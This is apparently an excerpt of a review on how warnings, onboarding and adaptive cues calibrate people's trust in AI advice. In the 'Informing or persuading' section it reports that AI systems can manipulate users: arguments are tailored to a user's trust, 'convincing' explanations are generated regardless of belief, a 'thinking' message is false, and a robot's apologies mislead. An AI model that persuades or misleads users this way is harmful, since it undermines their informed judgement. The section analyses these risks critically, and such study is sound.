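The possible harm is larger. When the model was right and the participant had been wrong, people switched to its answer 51% of the time with the cue and 71% without it. The odds ratio is 0.35, with an interval from 0.11 to 1.12, which only just includes 1 (no difference). Confidence followed a similar pattern. With the cue, it matched accuracy better when the model was wrong and worse when the model was right, although neither difference was clear in the main analysis.

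One might expect this warning to reduce trust generally, because it appeared in the same words whether the model was right or wrong. "Unfamiliar events" could describe almost any news story, so the warning gave readers little help in deciding which verdicts to doubt. A warning that appeared only on satire would at least separate some items from others, if the system could recognise satire. Designers could also use cues that adapt to the user's estimated trust.

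More specific warnings may work better. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. In the first, participants learned either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error, as a percentage. The Leiden cue gave no such figure, so readers could not tell how cautious to be.

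### Delay, first answers and gradual reveal

Designs that slow people down can work in different ways. Asking users to answer first commits them to a view before they know the AI's. They can then compare the advice with their own answer, but they may also feel they have to defend it. A delay gives users time but no task, so they may think about the meal or look at their phone. A gradual reveal like the one in Leiden shows the verdict from the start and delays only the reasons for it.

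*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) notes that the main cognitive forcing designs all withhold the recommendation at first. By that standard, the Leiden reveal is not cognitive forcing. The paper also objects that these designs explain only the option the AI has chosen and give users no help with the alternatives. The same is true of the Leiden reveal. A reader who doubts the verdict "fake" gets eight sets of highlighted words about how the model reached it, but no new facts about the news.

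Every participant in Leiden answered before seeing the advice, even on the screen without AI, so the experiment can't measure the effect of a first answer. It also tested the gradual reveal only on people who had already committed to an answer. Most products don't ask for a first answer, so their users would see the verdict before forming their own view, and the gradual reveal might do less to help them resist it.

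Making people answer first also takes time that some of them don't have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites an experiment that compared giving AI advice before and after people made an initial decision. Under time pressure, giving the advice first may offer a better trade-off between speed and accuracy.

### Checking or anchoring

Revealing an explanation gradually could have two opposite effects. It could encourage readers to check the verdict, because three words are easier to examine than a page full of coloured words, and a reader who sees that the verdict rests mainly on one emotive word may start to doubt it. Or it could anchor the reader's judgement to the first cue. The Leiden screen shows the strongest words first, and these will often support the verdict. By the time weaker or conflicting words appear, the reader may have stopped paying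 attention. The verdict itself could be a stronger anchor than any of the words, since it appears before all of them.

If people check the words successfully, they should follow wrong advice less often without rejecting more correct advice. If the first cue anchors them to the verdict, they should agree with the AI more often whether it is right or wrong. The Leiden figures fit the checking explanation somewhat better, but the extra time and clicking could have produced the same pattern.

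Changing the order would be a better test. One group could see the strongest words first, and another the same words starting with those that count against the verdict. If the first cue anchors people, the two groups' final answers should differ. If small steps encourage checking, the order should matter little, and both groups should do better than people who see the same words all at once for the same length of time. Yao suggests a time-matched comparison of this kind, or a static screen with an enforced delay.

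Recording an answer after every step would show when people make up their minds, but asking so often would itself make them think harder. The three-stage puzzle study recorded answers this way, but it always showed the parts in the same order, so it can't separate the two accounts either.

Such a test would need to be much larger. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful switching from 46% to 36%, each condition would need about 375 cases in which a participant starts with the right answer and the AI contradicts it. The Leiden experiment had 87 to 100 per condition. Quadrupling the number of participants to about 280 would supply roughly enough cases, but the researchers would also need more than ten news items on which the AI is wrong.

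## Telling users about an AI's limits before they start

The warning in Yao's news experiment appeared next to every verdict. A developer can instead explain an AI's limits once, in a tutorial or on a welcome screen, before users start. This is a simple kind of staged disclosure. It interrupts users less than repeated warnings, but they have to remember the limits and notice when they apply.

### Five introductions to one skin-lesion tool

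Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such introductions in a preregistered experiment with 418 people, chosen to represent the UK population. Each participant assessed an AI's analyses of 15 skin lesions. The AI was a real classifier that tells melanomas from harmless moles, and each analysis had the same layout, adapted from an earlier interactive system:

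- a melanoma score from 0 to 100, with higher values for a more likely melanoma
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which was low when the photo was unlike those the AI had learned from
- a saliency map, an image overlay marking the parts of the photo that most influenced the AI, together with an outline of the lesion drawn by an expert

All participants learned a rule of thumb for spotting melanomas and heard in everyday terms how accurate the AI was overall. They then got one of five introductions:

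- Little information: no example predictions.
- Confident examples: two predictions that the AI was sure about.
- Unconfident examples: two predictions that it was unsure about.
- Both: one example of each kind.
- Limits: one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's output a great deal, although the lesion was the same.

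For each lesion, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. They received £7.20, and the 10% whose estimates of the AI's accuracy were closest earned another £1.50.

Participants barely distinguished between the three ratings, which had correlations of .87 to .93. Ventura and colleagues combined the first two into one measure of trust. They also gave participants a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, before and after the 15 cases. The averages below come from their statistical models, with questionnaire scores rescaled from 0 to 100.

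| | Little information | Confident examples | Unconfident examples | Both | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the predictions | 67 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 73 |
| Estimated accuracy | 69 | 70 | 73 | 72 | 75 |
| Trust in the system afterwards | 68 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 75 |

### People who saw the limits trusted the AI more

The limits group trusted the predictions about 6 points more (roughly half a standard deviation) than the group with little information, although one might expect a demonstration of the AI's fragility to lower trust. The gap in estimated accuracy was also about 6 points. Both differences remained significant after Ventura and colleagues controlled for participants' knowledge, effort and general readiness to trust AI, but the difference in the questionnaire did not.

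The limits group had apparently taken in the demonstration, since they averaged 3.99 on a five-point scale in a check after the introduction, compared with 3.40 for the others. The limits group may have trusted the AI more because its makers seemed honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes survey respondents who read AI disclaimers this way, including one who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. That survey is weak evidence, because it had 52 respondents and they made no decisions. They also rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had no disclaimer, almost as high as for texts that did (3.23 to 3.40).

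The simpler explanation is that any extra information raised trust. The limits group saw two examples as well as the demonstration, while the group with little information saw neither. The fair comparison is with the group that saw the same two kinds of example but no demonstration. Those two groups differed by only about 2 points in trust (p = .42) and about 3 in estimated accuracy (p = .19). Whether the examples were confident or unconfident also made no significant difference.

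### Measuring the gap between trust and performance

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's trust ratings and a benchmark of the AI's performance. If someone's ratings averaged 70 and the AI was right on 60% of their cases, they were 10 points off.

The study used six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the participant's own 15 cases, its precision (the share of its melanoma warnings that were right) and its recall (the share of actual melanomas it caught). For trust in the predictions, the limits group and the group with little information differed significantly in their distance from three benchmarks. For estimated accuracy, they differed on four. No other introduction affected calibration as consistently, so the paper concludes that only the disclosure of limits reliably affects it, and only in the ratings of individual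 cases. With controls, the questionnaire showed no such difference.

"Reliably" is too strong for a result that held on three or four of six benchmarks, and a difference in how far trust was from a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean it was closer. Raising average trust from 67 to 73, for example, brings it closer to a benchmark of 80 but further from one of 60. The paper's discussion is more cautious than its abstract, describing the differences as inconsistent and the hypothesis as partly confirmed. In all five groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy participants had encountered, so by that benchmark the group given little information had no clear excess or lack of trust for the disclosure to correct.

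The main models also used each participant's average rating over the 15 cases, so they can't show whether the demonstration made people rate wrong predictions lower than correct ones, a distinction Liao and Sundar call resolution. The researchers have published the data, so someone could still check this.

### The cases people happened to see

Ventura and colleagues prepared five sets of 15 cases and randomly assigned each participant one set. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one, an uncertain one, and some cases with conflicting signals, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. They drew nine further cases at random from photos not used to train the AI, with at least one of each kind of correct and wrong prediction.

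The set of cases explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did:

| Share of variation explained | By the set of cases | Added by the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the predictions | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Distance between that trust and the benchmarks | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Distance between that estimate and the benchmarks | 33.1% | 3.1% |

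Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were. But much of the jump from 6.4% to 30.6% could come from how the benchmarks are calculated. Most are based on the set itself, so they differ between sets even if people's ratings don't. Suppose everyone rates the AI at 70, and it is right on 10 of 15 cases in one set and 13 of 15 in another. People with the first set are 3 points off and people with the second are 17 points off, even though nobody responded to the quality of the predictions. The same problem appears in the trust questionnaire, where the set of cases explained 0.2% of the variation in scores but an average of 12.4% of the variation in their distance from the benchmarks.

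The ratings are therefore the better guide to what influenced people. The cases affected the ratings only slightly more than the introduction did. Even the cases' effect may have come from the scores on the screen, because participants never found out which predictions were right.

The lack of feedback also helps to explain why experience brought no steady improvement. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points over the whole task, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the introductions. The researchers could not get dependable estimates of how calibration changed from case to case. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that users in general fail to learn from experience. In Li and Steyvers's dot task, people who found out the answer after every round learned a great deal in 50 rounds. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback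 on Trust in AI* (2021) also reports that trust and performance generally rose over time when people learned the outcomes. However, when trusting the AI had made someone's answer worse, their trust fell and their next answer tended to be worse too.

### What 15 cases can teach

Even with feedback, 15 cases are a small sample. If an AI is right 80% of the time, about one user in six will see it get 10 or fewer of 15 random cases right, and another one in six will see it get 14 or 15 right. Users in these two groups could reason sensibly from what they saw and still disagree about whether the AI is excellent or mediocre. Recall is even harder to judge, because if only four of the lesions are melanomas, one miss lowers it from 100% to 75%.

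A one-time disclosure can be useful here because the developer has tested the AI on far more cases than any new user has seen. An introduction could say, "You may see a run of good or bad answers, but over thousands of photos the AI is right about 80% of the time." However, users can't tell from an overall figure which answers to doubt.

An introduction can help users judge a particular answer only if it names a sign they can recognise later. The demonstration in the skin-lesion study did this only in part. Participants learned that blur could change the output, but they judged fixed images and could not retake or rotate a photo to see whether the score changed. A real app could let users do that, or it could repeat the warning when they submit a blurred photo so that they don't have to remember it.

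Small sets of cases are a problem for researchers too. If every participant gets the same few cases, researchers can't tell whether the result would hold for other cases. Yao's news experiment and Cohen and colleagues' later experiments have this weakness. Five sets are better than one, but still few for estimating how much sets vary. Drawing a new random set for each participant from a large pool would be better still.

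### When the error comes and how serious it is

The order in which users see cases is also a kind of staging, because people learn about an AI's weaknesses when they see it make mistakes. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, FAccT 2025) studied this with 364 people.

Participants acted as military operators looking for security threats or as moderators protecting teenagers on social media. Each saw 14 images labelled by an AI, said whether they agreed with each label and then learned the correct answer. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. An earlier group of 117 raters had judged the false alarms severe or minor. Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about their trust in the AI on a five-point scale. The table gives the averages.

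| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A severe error lowered trust, most of all when it came last, while a minor error made almost no difference wherever it came. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

It can be reasonable to trust an AI less after a severe error, because the harm an error causes matters as well as how often errors happen. It is harder to justify trusting the AI more or less depending on when the error occurred. Everyone who saw a severe error saw 13 correct labels and one wrong one, which is the same evidence about the AI in any order, unless they thought it was getting better or worse.

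The evidence for timing is weaker than the evidence for severity. The timing result in the main analysis (p < .001) includes people who saw no error, so it partly reflects the difference between seeing an error and seeing none. Without them, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = .047), and its interaction with severity was no longer significant (p = .08). A severe error lowered trust by 0.26 points more when it came last than when it came first. With about 45 people in each group, that difference is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. For comparison, the two groups in the last column differed by 0.14 points, although neither saw an error.

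Freel and colleagues also conclude that late, severe errors matter more in a military setting, because all the significant differences between individual groups occurred in that setting. But when they directly tested whether the pattern differed between the two settings, they found no evidence that it did (p = .58).

Other studies differ on how the timing of errors matters. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project summary, reports that early mistakes hurt confidence more than later ones, which users generally forgive. In two experiments described in *When Algorithms Err*, the effect of a serious error on reliance depended both on whether it came early or late and on how people used the algorithm.

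Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure. After an error on the first image, the AI's record is 0 out of 1, so a user has good reason to hesitate over the next few. By the fourteenth image the record is 13 out of 14, and the early mistake may matter less to the user. An error just before the questionnaire is still fresh in people's minds when they answer it, but can't affect their earlier decisions. Early errors could therefore do more harm to decisions during use, while late errors could do more harm to final ratings.

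Freel and colleagues worry that a product could exploit this by ending each session with its most impressive answers. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest that sensitive systems keep a chronological log that nobody can alter. The same concern applies to introductions. A tutorial that shows a serious failure and then five successes may leave a better impression than one that shows the successes first, though neither experiment tested this.

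### Ratings and decisions

Neither the skin-lesion study nor the error-timing study shows whether people made better decisions. Ventura and colleagues collected only ratings, so participants never had to decide whether someone should see a doctor. Freel and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with every label but analysed only the questionnaire. Their design was also poorly suited to measuring over-reliance, because each person saw at most one wrong label, and people who saw it last made no later decisions that it could influence.

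In a small student experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, in line with Freel and colleagues' averages. But the timing made no significant difference to how closely they followed its advice.

Two other experiments did measure what people do after a more active introduction. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), users learned rules about when to rely on an AI. On a task with images of road scenes, people alone and the AI alone were each right about 79% of the time, and people using the AI without training were right 77.2% of the time. Training raised their accuracy by 5.4%, making them more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On multiple-choice exam questions, where the AI was about 20 points better than people, training did not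 improve accuracy. The paper suggests this was partly because the AI's explanations often already expressed doubt.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to examine an AI's performance critically, as if debugging it, in the hope that they would learn when to rely on it. Participants relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing its weaknesses early made people wary of it in general. In the skin-lesion study, by contrast, people who saw the AI's weaknesses gave it higher ratings. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused the contrast, but neither provides evidence that people learned which answers to doubt.

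## Cues that change with the user's trust

An introduction gives every user the same information, whether they trust the AI too much or too little. An adaptive cue is meant to reach only the users who need it, at the moment they need it. A system can decide when to show one in four steps:

1. Estimate how reliable the AI is.
2. Estimate how far the user trusts it, from the user's behaviour or answers to questions.
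3. Compare the two estimates.
4. If they differ by more than a set threshold, intervene, for instance with a warning or an explanation.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, give a simple rule for the comparison. They express both estimates as numbers from 0 to 1 and define

gap = human trust − machine trustworthiness.

A gap above a threshold τ counts as over-trust, and a gap below −τ counts as under-trust. Anything in between counts as well calibrated and triggers no warning.

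Suppose the mole app is right about 60% of blurred photos, so its trustworthiness for them is 0.60. If it estimates a user's trust at 0.85, the gap is 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. This is above the app's threshold of 0.15, so the app warns the user to check the answer. A user with a trust of 0.70 would see no warning, because the gap would be only 0.10. For a user with a trust of 0.40, the gap would be −0.20, and the app might give reasons for its answer.

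### A chatbot with a hidden operator

Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that applied this rule. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, which produced 144 recorded steps. Participants accepted or rejected each answer and filled in four short ratings. The software combined the decision and the ratings into a trust score, in which the decision counted for about 85%.

The trustworthiness score depended on a human operator, whose part in the conversation the participants did not know about. The operator sometimes changed a participant's prompt to make the chatbot commit an error, correct one or explain itself, and recorded each event as good or bad evidence. The score was

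trustworthiness = t + u/2,

where t is the weight of the evidence that the system is trustworthy and u is the weight that remains undecided.

The study shows that software can keep both scores up to date and use them to trigger messages. It doesn't test whether the messages improve decisions, because there was no comparison group and the operator chose when to step in. The proposed next version would collect evidence about reliability automatically and randomise the interventions.

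Running the system also exposed problems with the rule. Trustworthiness started at 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test called MMLU. Participants' trust scores started at 0.66 on average, so the rule classed all 15 as under-trusting before they had seen any answers. The message for under-trust was "The system performs well in general. You can rely on it to improve efficiency." That is poor advice for someone about to use a general chatbot for legal work, where some caution is reasonable. The opening questionnaire also counted worries about privacy as signs of trust, because its scoring did not reverse those items.

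The thresholds were 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law, the field where the researchers wanted the system to be most sensitive. The gap exceeded the threshold for its field on 103 of the 144 steps. Even the threshold of 0.15 in the mole example would have triggered a response on about half the steps. Law had the lowest threshold but the fewest responses, because the gaps happened to be smaller there.

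The gap can also narrow without any improvement in the user's judgement. When the system detected over-trust, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases. But the operator recorded each correction as good evidence, which raised the trustworthiness score. In three of the six cases, the participant's trust also rose.

### Drones in a storm

The approach began with Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, who avoided measuring trust directly. They assumed that people hand a task to a machine when they expect it to do better than they would themselves. This gives two definitions:

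over-trust: the user chooses the machine, but P(user) > P(machine)

under-trust: the user does the task, but P(user) < P(machine)

Here P(user) and P(machine) are their real chances of success.

These definitions can disagree with the gap rule. Suppose the user with a trust of 0.85 would be right about only 55% of blurred photos without the app. The gap rule triggers a warning because the app is right about only 60% of them. Okamura and Yamada's rule does not, because following the app is the better choice. If the warning led the user to ignore the app, the user's accuracy would fall from 60% to 55%.

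Okamura and Yamada also had a reason for interrupting people who rely too much on a machine. Such people need new evidence to change their minds but may not get any until they change their behaviour, and a cue could break this cycle.

In their experiment, 194 people flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint they could let the drone look for potholes or inspect a photo themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints, when its accuracy fell to 50%. Participants could hear the storm and see the poor visibility, and an on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability. The instructions also gave the accuracy of people doing the task by hand, which was about 75%.

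During the storm, participants got a cue when they chose the drone if they had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. One group saw a red warning triangle, one heard a falling tone, one saw a drone with cartoon eyes, and one read "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group got no cue. The analysis covers 116 people and excludes the other 78, who steered away from the checkpoints and ran out of time.

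| | No cue | Triangle | Tone | Cartoon eyes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected by hand, good weather | 15% | 11% | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Inspected by hand, storm | 22% | 37% | 42% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct results, storm | 60% | 62% | 65% | 62% | 72% |

People without a cue barely changed their behaviour, despite the thunder and the indicator. The text cue had a large effect and was the only cue that differed significantly from no cue in how often people inspected by hand. Okamura and Yamada also count the other three cues as effective, but only because manual inspection rose significantly within those groups and not in the group without a cue.

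Accuracy in the storm did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = .18), but the text probably did improve it. When people inspected by hand in the storm, they were right about 86% of the time. Given that figure and the choices in the table, accuracy should be about 58% without a cue and 73% with the text, which is close to the observed results. The text group was also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

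The experiment can't show that the adaptive timing mattered, because no group saw the same sentence throughout the storm. The researchers had made the drone worse than people in bad weather, so "over-trust" meant choosing the drone in a storm. A fixed notice such as "Inspect by hand in bad weather" might have worked as well. Some participants may also have obeyed the sentence without reconsidering the drone's reliability.

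Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), describes two further drone experiments. In one, conditions alternated between encouraging over-trust and encouraging under-trust. In the other, participants continuously steered a semi-autonomous drone. Okamura concludes that the method worked in both.

### Reasons for sceptics and doubts for believers

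The drone cues did not include any reason the machine might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* tested cues with more content on two tasks. People with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions with two options, and were right 67% of the time without help. Doctors chose among four diagnoses for a list of symptoms, and were right 74% of the time without help.

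Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave an initial answer, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. For the science questions, the researchers tested one AI with calibrated confidence scores and an overconfident one with inflated scores. The doctors had only the calibrated AI. The calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%.

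Srinivasan and Thomason's figures for over-reliance and under-reliance cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Before testing any cue, they found that doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between .80 and .95. Spillner and colleagues' student experiment found a much lower correlation of .25, partly because Srinivasan and Thomason compared averages for each trust level, which hide the differences between individuals.

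When trust was below 5, the adaptive version added three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. When trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, which kept the AI's answer but offered one or two reasons it might be wrong. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses. The table shows the changes compared with no intervention, as ranges across the three settings. Each intervention's changes cover only decisions made at the trust level that triggered it.

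| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Sum of the two | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Final accuracy | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

Showing the same explanations all the time helped less and sometimes did harm. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate overall. With the overconfident AI, people did worse at high trust when they always saw counter-explanations than when they saw none. In a further experiment, accuracy on both the science questions and the diagnoses was highest when both kinds of explanation were used, each at its own trust level.

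Srinivasan and Thomason also tested pauses without explanations on the science questions. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. This pause appeared only when the user seemed too trusting, unlike the fixed waits in the meal experiment. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. Since a pause alone can change decisions, the 15-second wait may account for part of the supporting explanations' effect.

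In the last experiment, a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, answered the science questions for two groups of 30 people:

| | No intervention | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, low trust | 65% | 44% |
| Over-reliance, high trust | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final decisions, low or high trust | 58% | 68% |

These results are among the best evidence for any design that stages information, because they cover both kinds of error and come from several experiments. But many of the low-trust decisions came from a few distrustful people. When the researchers calculated results for each person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at low or high trust. Explanations can also change later trust, so the people who still have low trust late in a session may differ between the groups. Counting all disagreements with the AI avoids that problem. By that measure,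 the improvements mostly remained but were smaller, and the paper doesn't test them for significance.

The system in these experiments intervened whenever trust was above 8, without comparing that trust with the AI's reliability. This suited an AI that was right about 70% of the time, but trust above 8 would be justified if the AI were right 95% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with reliability in future work.

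### Noisy estimates of trust

Adaptive cues depend on estimates that can easily be wrong. Suppose the estimates of trust and trustworthiness each have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The error in the gap between them then has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.15, the system would raise a false alarm in about 29% of checks on a user whose trust was exactly right. It would also miss about 24% of cases with a true gap of 0.25. Raising the threshold to 0.30 would cut false alarms to 3%, but the system would miss 64% of those cases.

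Participants in *Adjust for Trust* reported their trust after every problem, which few real users would tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of the session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their five methods did well. The correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51 in new sessions, and the F1 score for detecting low or high trust never exceeded 0.5. An F1 score of 0.5 could mean, for example, that half the cases flagged are wrong and half the real cases are missed. The good results with explanations came from a system that had users' reported trust, and they may shrink if the system has to estimate it.

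Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, report much better predictions of trust, with a typical error of under 2 points on a 0–100 scale. But participants could see their earlier ratings while giving each new one, so the ratings probably changed slowly. The predictor's inputs also included whether the AI had been right each time. Both make trust easier to predict than it would be in most products.

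A different solution is to predict what the user will do, without estimating trust at all. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, trained a model to predict whether a person would give the next task to an AI. It makes one prediction with a cue and one without. The system shows the cue if

|r₀ − p| − |r₁ − p|

is large enough, where p is the AI's chance of success, and r₀ and r₁ are the predicted chances that the user relies on it without and with the cue. Suppose p is 0.3 and the user has a 0.8 chance of relying on the AI. A cue that would lower this to 0.4 is worth showing, because it would reduce the mismatch from 0.5 to 0.1. A cue that would only lower it to 0.75 may not be worth the interruption.

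Fukuchi and Yamada asked people to type the characters in 60 distorted images or leave them to an AI that was right half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence score. A model trained on data from 151 people predicted their choices with about 82% accuracy, and a system used its predictions to select when to show the cue. The system was then tested on 52 other people. When cues appeared at random, people chose less well between doing the task themselves and leaving it to the AI as the number of cues fell. When the system selected the cues, the number made little difference (p = .007 for the contrast). This suggests that a system can leave out many cues without harm, even with imperfect predictions. But the people with random cues came from the earlier data collection, so the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

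### When reliability on the case is unknown

However accurately the system measures trust, it also needs an estimate of how reliable the AI is on the current case. Suppose the mole app is right 80% of the time and a user's trust is 0.80. If the app compares trust only with its overall accuracy, the gap is zero for every photo, so it never shows the user a warning, even when a photo is blurred. Using a benchmark score instead of the app's overall accuracy would be worse, because the benchmark may cover quite different tasks.

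In the drone experiment, the weather was an obvious sign of reliability and the researchers controlled it. Many products have similar signs, such as blur, missing data or an unusual patient. A developer can test the AI on such cases and use the AI's error rates on them in the rule. Without such a sign, the system has to rely on the AI's own confidence scores, which can be miscalibrated.

Warmsley and colleagues tested how much the quality of that confidence matters. Participants worked with two image classifiers, both right about 80% of the time, and decided whether to label each image themselves. Each classifier displayed a request for help when its confidence was low. One took its confidence from its output probabilities, while the other used a second network trained to predict whether the classifier's label was right. In the first round, with eight people, the better confidence estimate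 reduced over-reliance from about 48% to 24% and under-reliance from about 23% to 10%. Accuracy rose from 90% to 95%.

Both classifiers adapted their requests for help, so the experiment shows the value of good confidence estimates, not of adaptation. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists from the company that ran the study, and the images showed everyday things such as cats and ships. Warmsley and colleagues also acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations. This is a serious limit because users most need a warning in new situations.

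### Informing or persuading

A system that chooses its arguments according to the user's attitude could manipulate people. Suppose two doctors see the same patient and the same AI diagnosis. Under the rule in *Adjust for Trust*, the doctor with low trust reads only reasons to accept the diagnosis, while the doctor with high trust also reads reasons to doubt it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor with low trust sees an argument for the mistake but not the counter-argument that the system has available.

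The way Srinivasan and Thomason produced the explanations makes this worry more serious. They asked GPT-4o for a "convincing" case for each option, even if it did not believe the option was correct. The message about the AI thinking was also false, since no extra reasoning took place. Their experiments were harmless tests, but a product that worked this way would break their own rule that designers should not misrepresent an AI's beliefs.

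An earlier experiment shows that cues can move trust in the wrong direction. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) had people play a ten-round rescue game with a robot. After each round, before seeing the robot's score, they decided whether to accept its results. One robot lost points in every round but apologised and promised to improve. After its first message, the number of people who accepted its results rose from 10 to 18. Another robot gained points in every round but predicted that it would do badly, and acceptance fell from 23 to 13. These results are preliminary, and the groups were small.

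Srinivasan and Thomason reply that their cues aim to correct a bias, and they recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. They did not test whether such a notice protects people. Their results are a better defence of the cues. If an explanation only persuaded people, they would switch to the AI's answer more often whether it was correct or wrong. If both rates rose by 20 points, under-reliance would fall by 20 points and over-reliance would rise by 20, leaving their sum unchanged. The sum fell in all three settings, so people became better at telling correct advice from wrong.

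That evidence comes from people who learned the correct answer after every problem, so they could notice when a persuasive explanation had misled them and become more careful. Few users outside an experiment get such feedback.

The experiment with LLaMA suggests a more honest way to produce the explanations. The system ran the model ten times on each question and took the most common answer. It took the supporting explanation from a run that reached that answer and the counter-explanation from a run that reached the other one. Both explanations were therefore part of how the model had arrived at its answers, rather than arguments written to fit the user. When all ten runs gave the same wrong answer, however, the system had no counter-explanation to show.

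Designers could also make both explanations available to everyone and use the trust estimate only to decide which one opens first. A sceptical doctor could still find the reasons for doubt. This would answer much of the objection, though it depends on the doctor opening the second explanation.

A company's interests can also affect which cues it shows. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a maker of medical AI may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the resulting harm. A company that earns money from use has the opposite incentive. It could reassure sceptics, leave out the warnings for people who trust the system too much, and still describe the product as adapting to trust. An auditor could check for this by counting how often the system shows each kind of cue and testing whether the cues reduce both kinds of error.

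### Warnings that people ignore

People may stop noticing warnings that appear often, as they may with labels saying that AI was used. In the CRiDiT study, the over-trust warning read "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." It appeared 26 times without any change to the chatbot's next answer, and the participant's trust score stayed the same in 21 of those cases. The wording was the same for every answer, as it was for the warning in Yao's news experiment.

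In the rescue game, participants began to ignore the robot's messages after about two rounds. The messages were misleading, and anyone who compared them with the scores had good reason to ignore them, so this is weak evidence that people tire of warnings.

Accurate cues may stay effective for longer. In the drone experiment, the text cue appeared for 45% of participants at the tenth checkpoint and only 7% at the fifteenth, because fewer were relying on the drone. The share shown the cartoon eyes rose from 47% to 63%. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a cue should point to the user's next action, which the text did by mentioning the choice. But the storm lasted only nine of the analysed checkpoints, too short a period to show what happens after weeks of use.

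Adapting to users who ignore cues can backfire. In the first round of Warmsley and colleagues' experiment, the classifier asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold, and it lowered that threshold by five points whenever a participant refused. This spares users unnecessary requests, but someone who trusts the classifier too much and ignores justified requests will also get fewer of those. A safer rule would lower the threshold after a refusal only if the classifier's answers had turned out to be correct.

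## Grades and labels for whole AI products

Adaptive cues can help only people who already use an AI. The case for a single-shot label is strongest when someone is choosing between two AI products in a shop or an app store, because they have to judge the products before seeing any of their answers, usually within a few minutes.

### Why a buyer needs something short

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two mole-checking apps, one right in 80 cases out of 100 and the other in 60. As with the 15 skin lesions, a short trial would be little help. If the buyer tried both apps on ten photos, the weaker one would do at least as well as the better one more than a fifth of the time. With a grade based on thorough tests, the buyer could see at a glance which app was more accurate.

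The choice of app has a large effect on users' decisions. In the earlier example, users of interface A made 13 more correct decisions per 100 with the better app than with the weaker one, although they were no better at judging single answers. Everyone who looks at the package also sees the grade, so its effect doesn't depend on how many people open further information.

### Traffic lights on fridges and voice assistants

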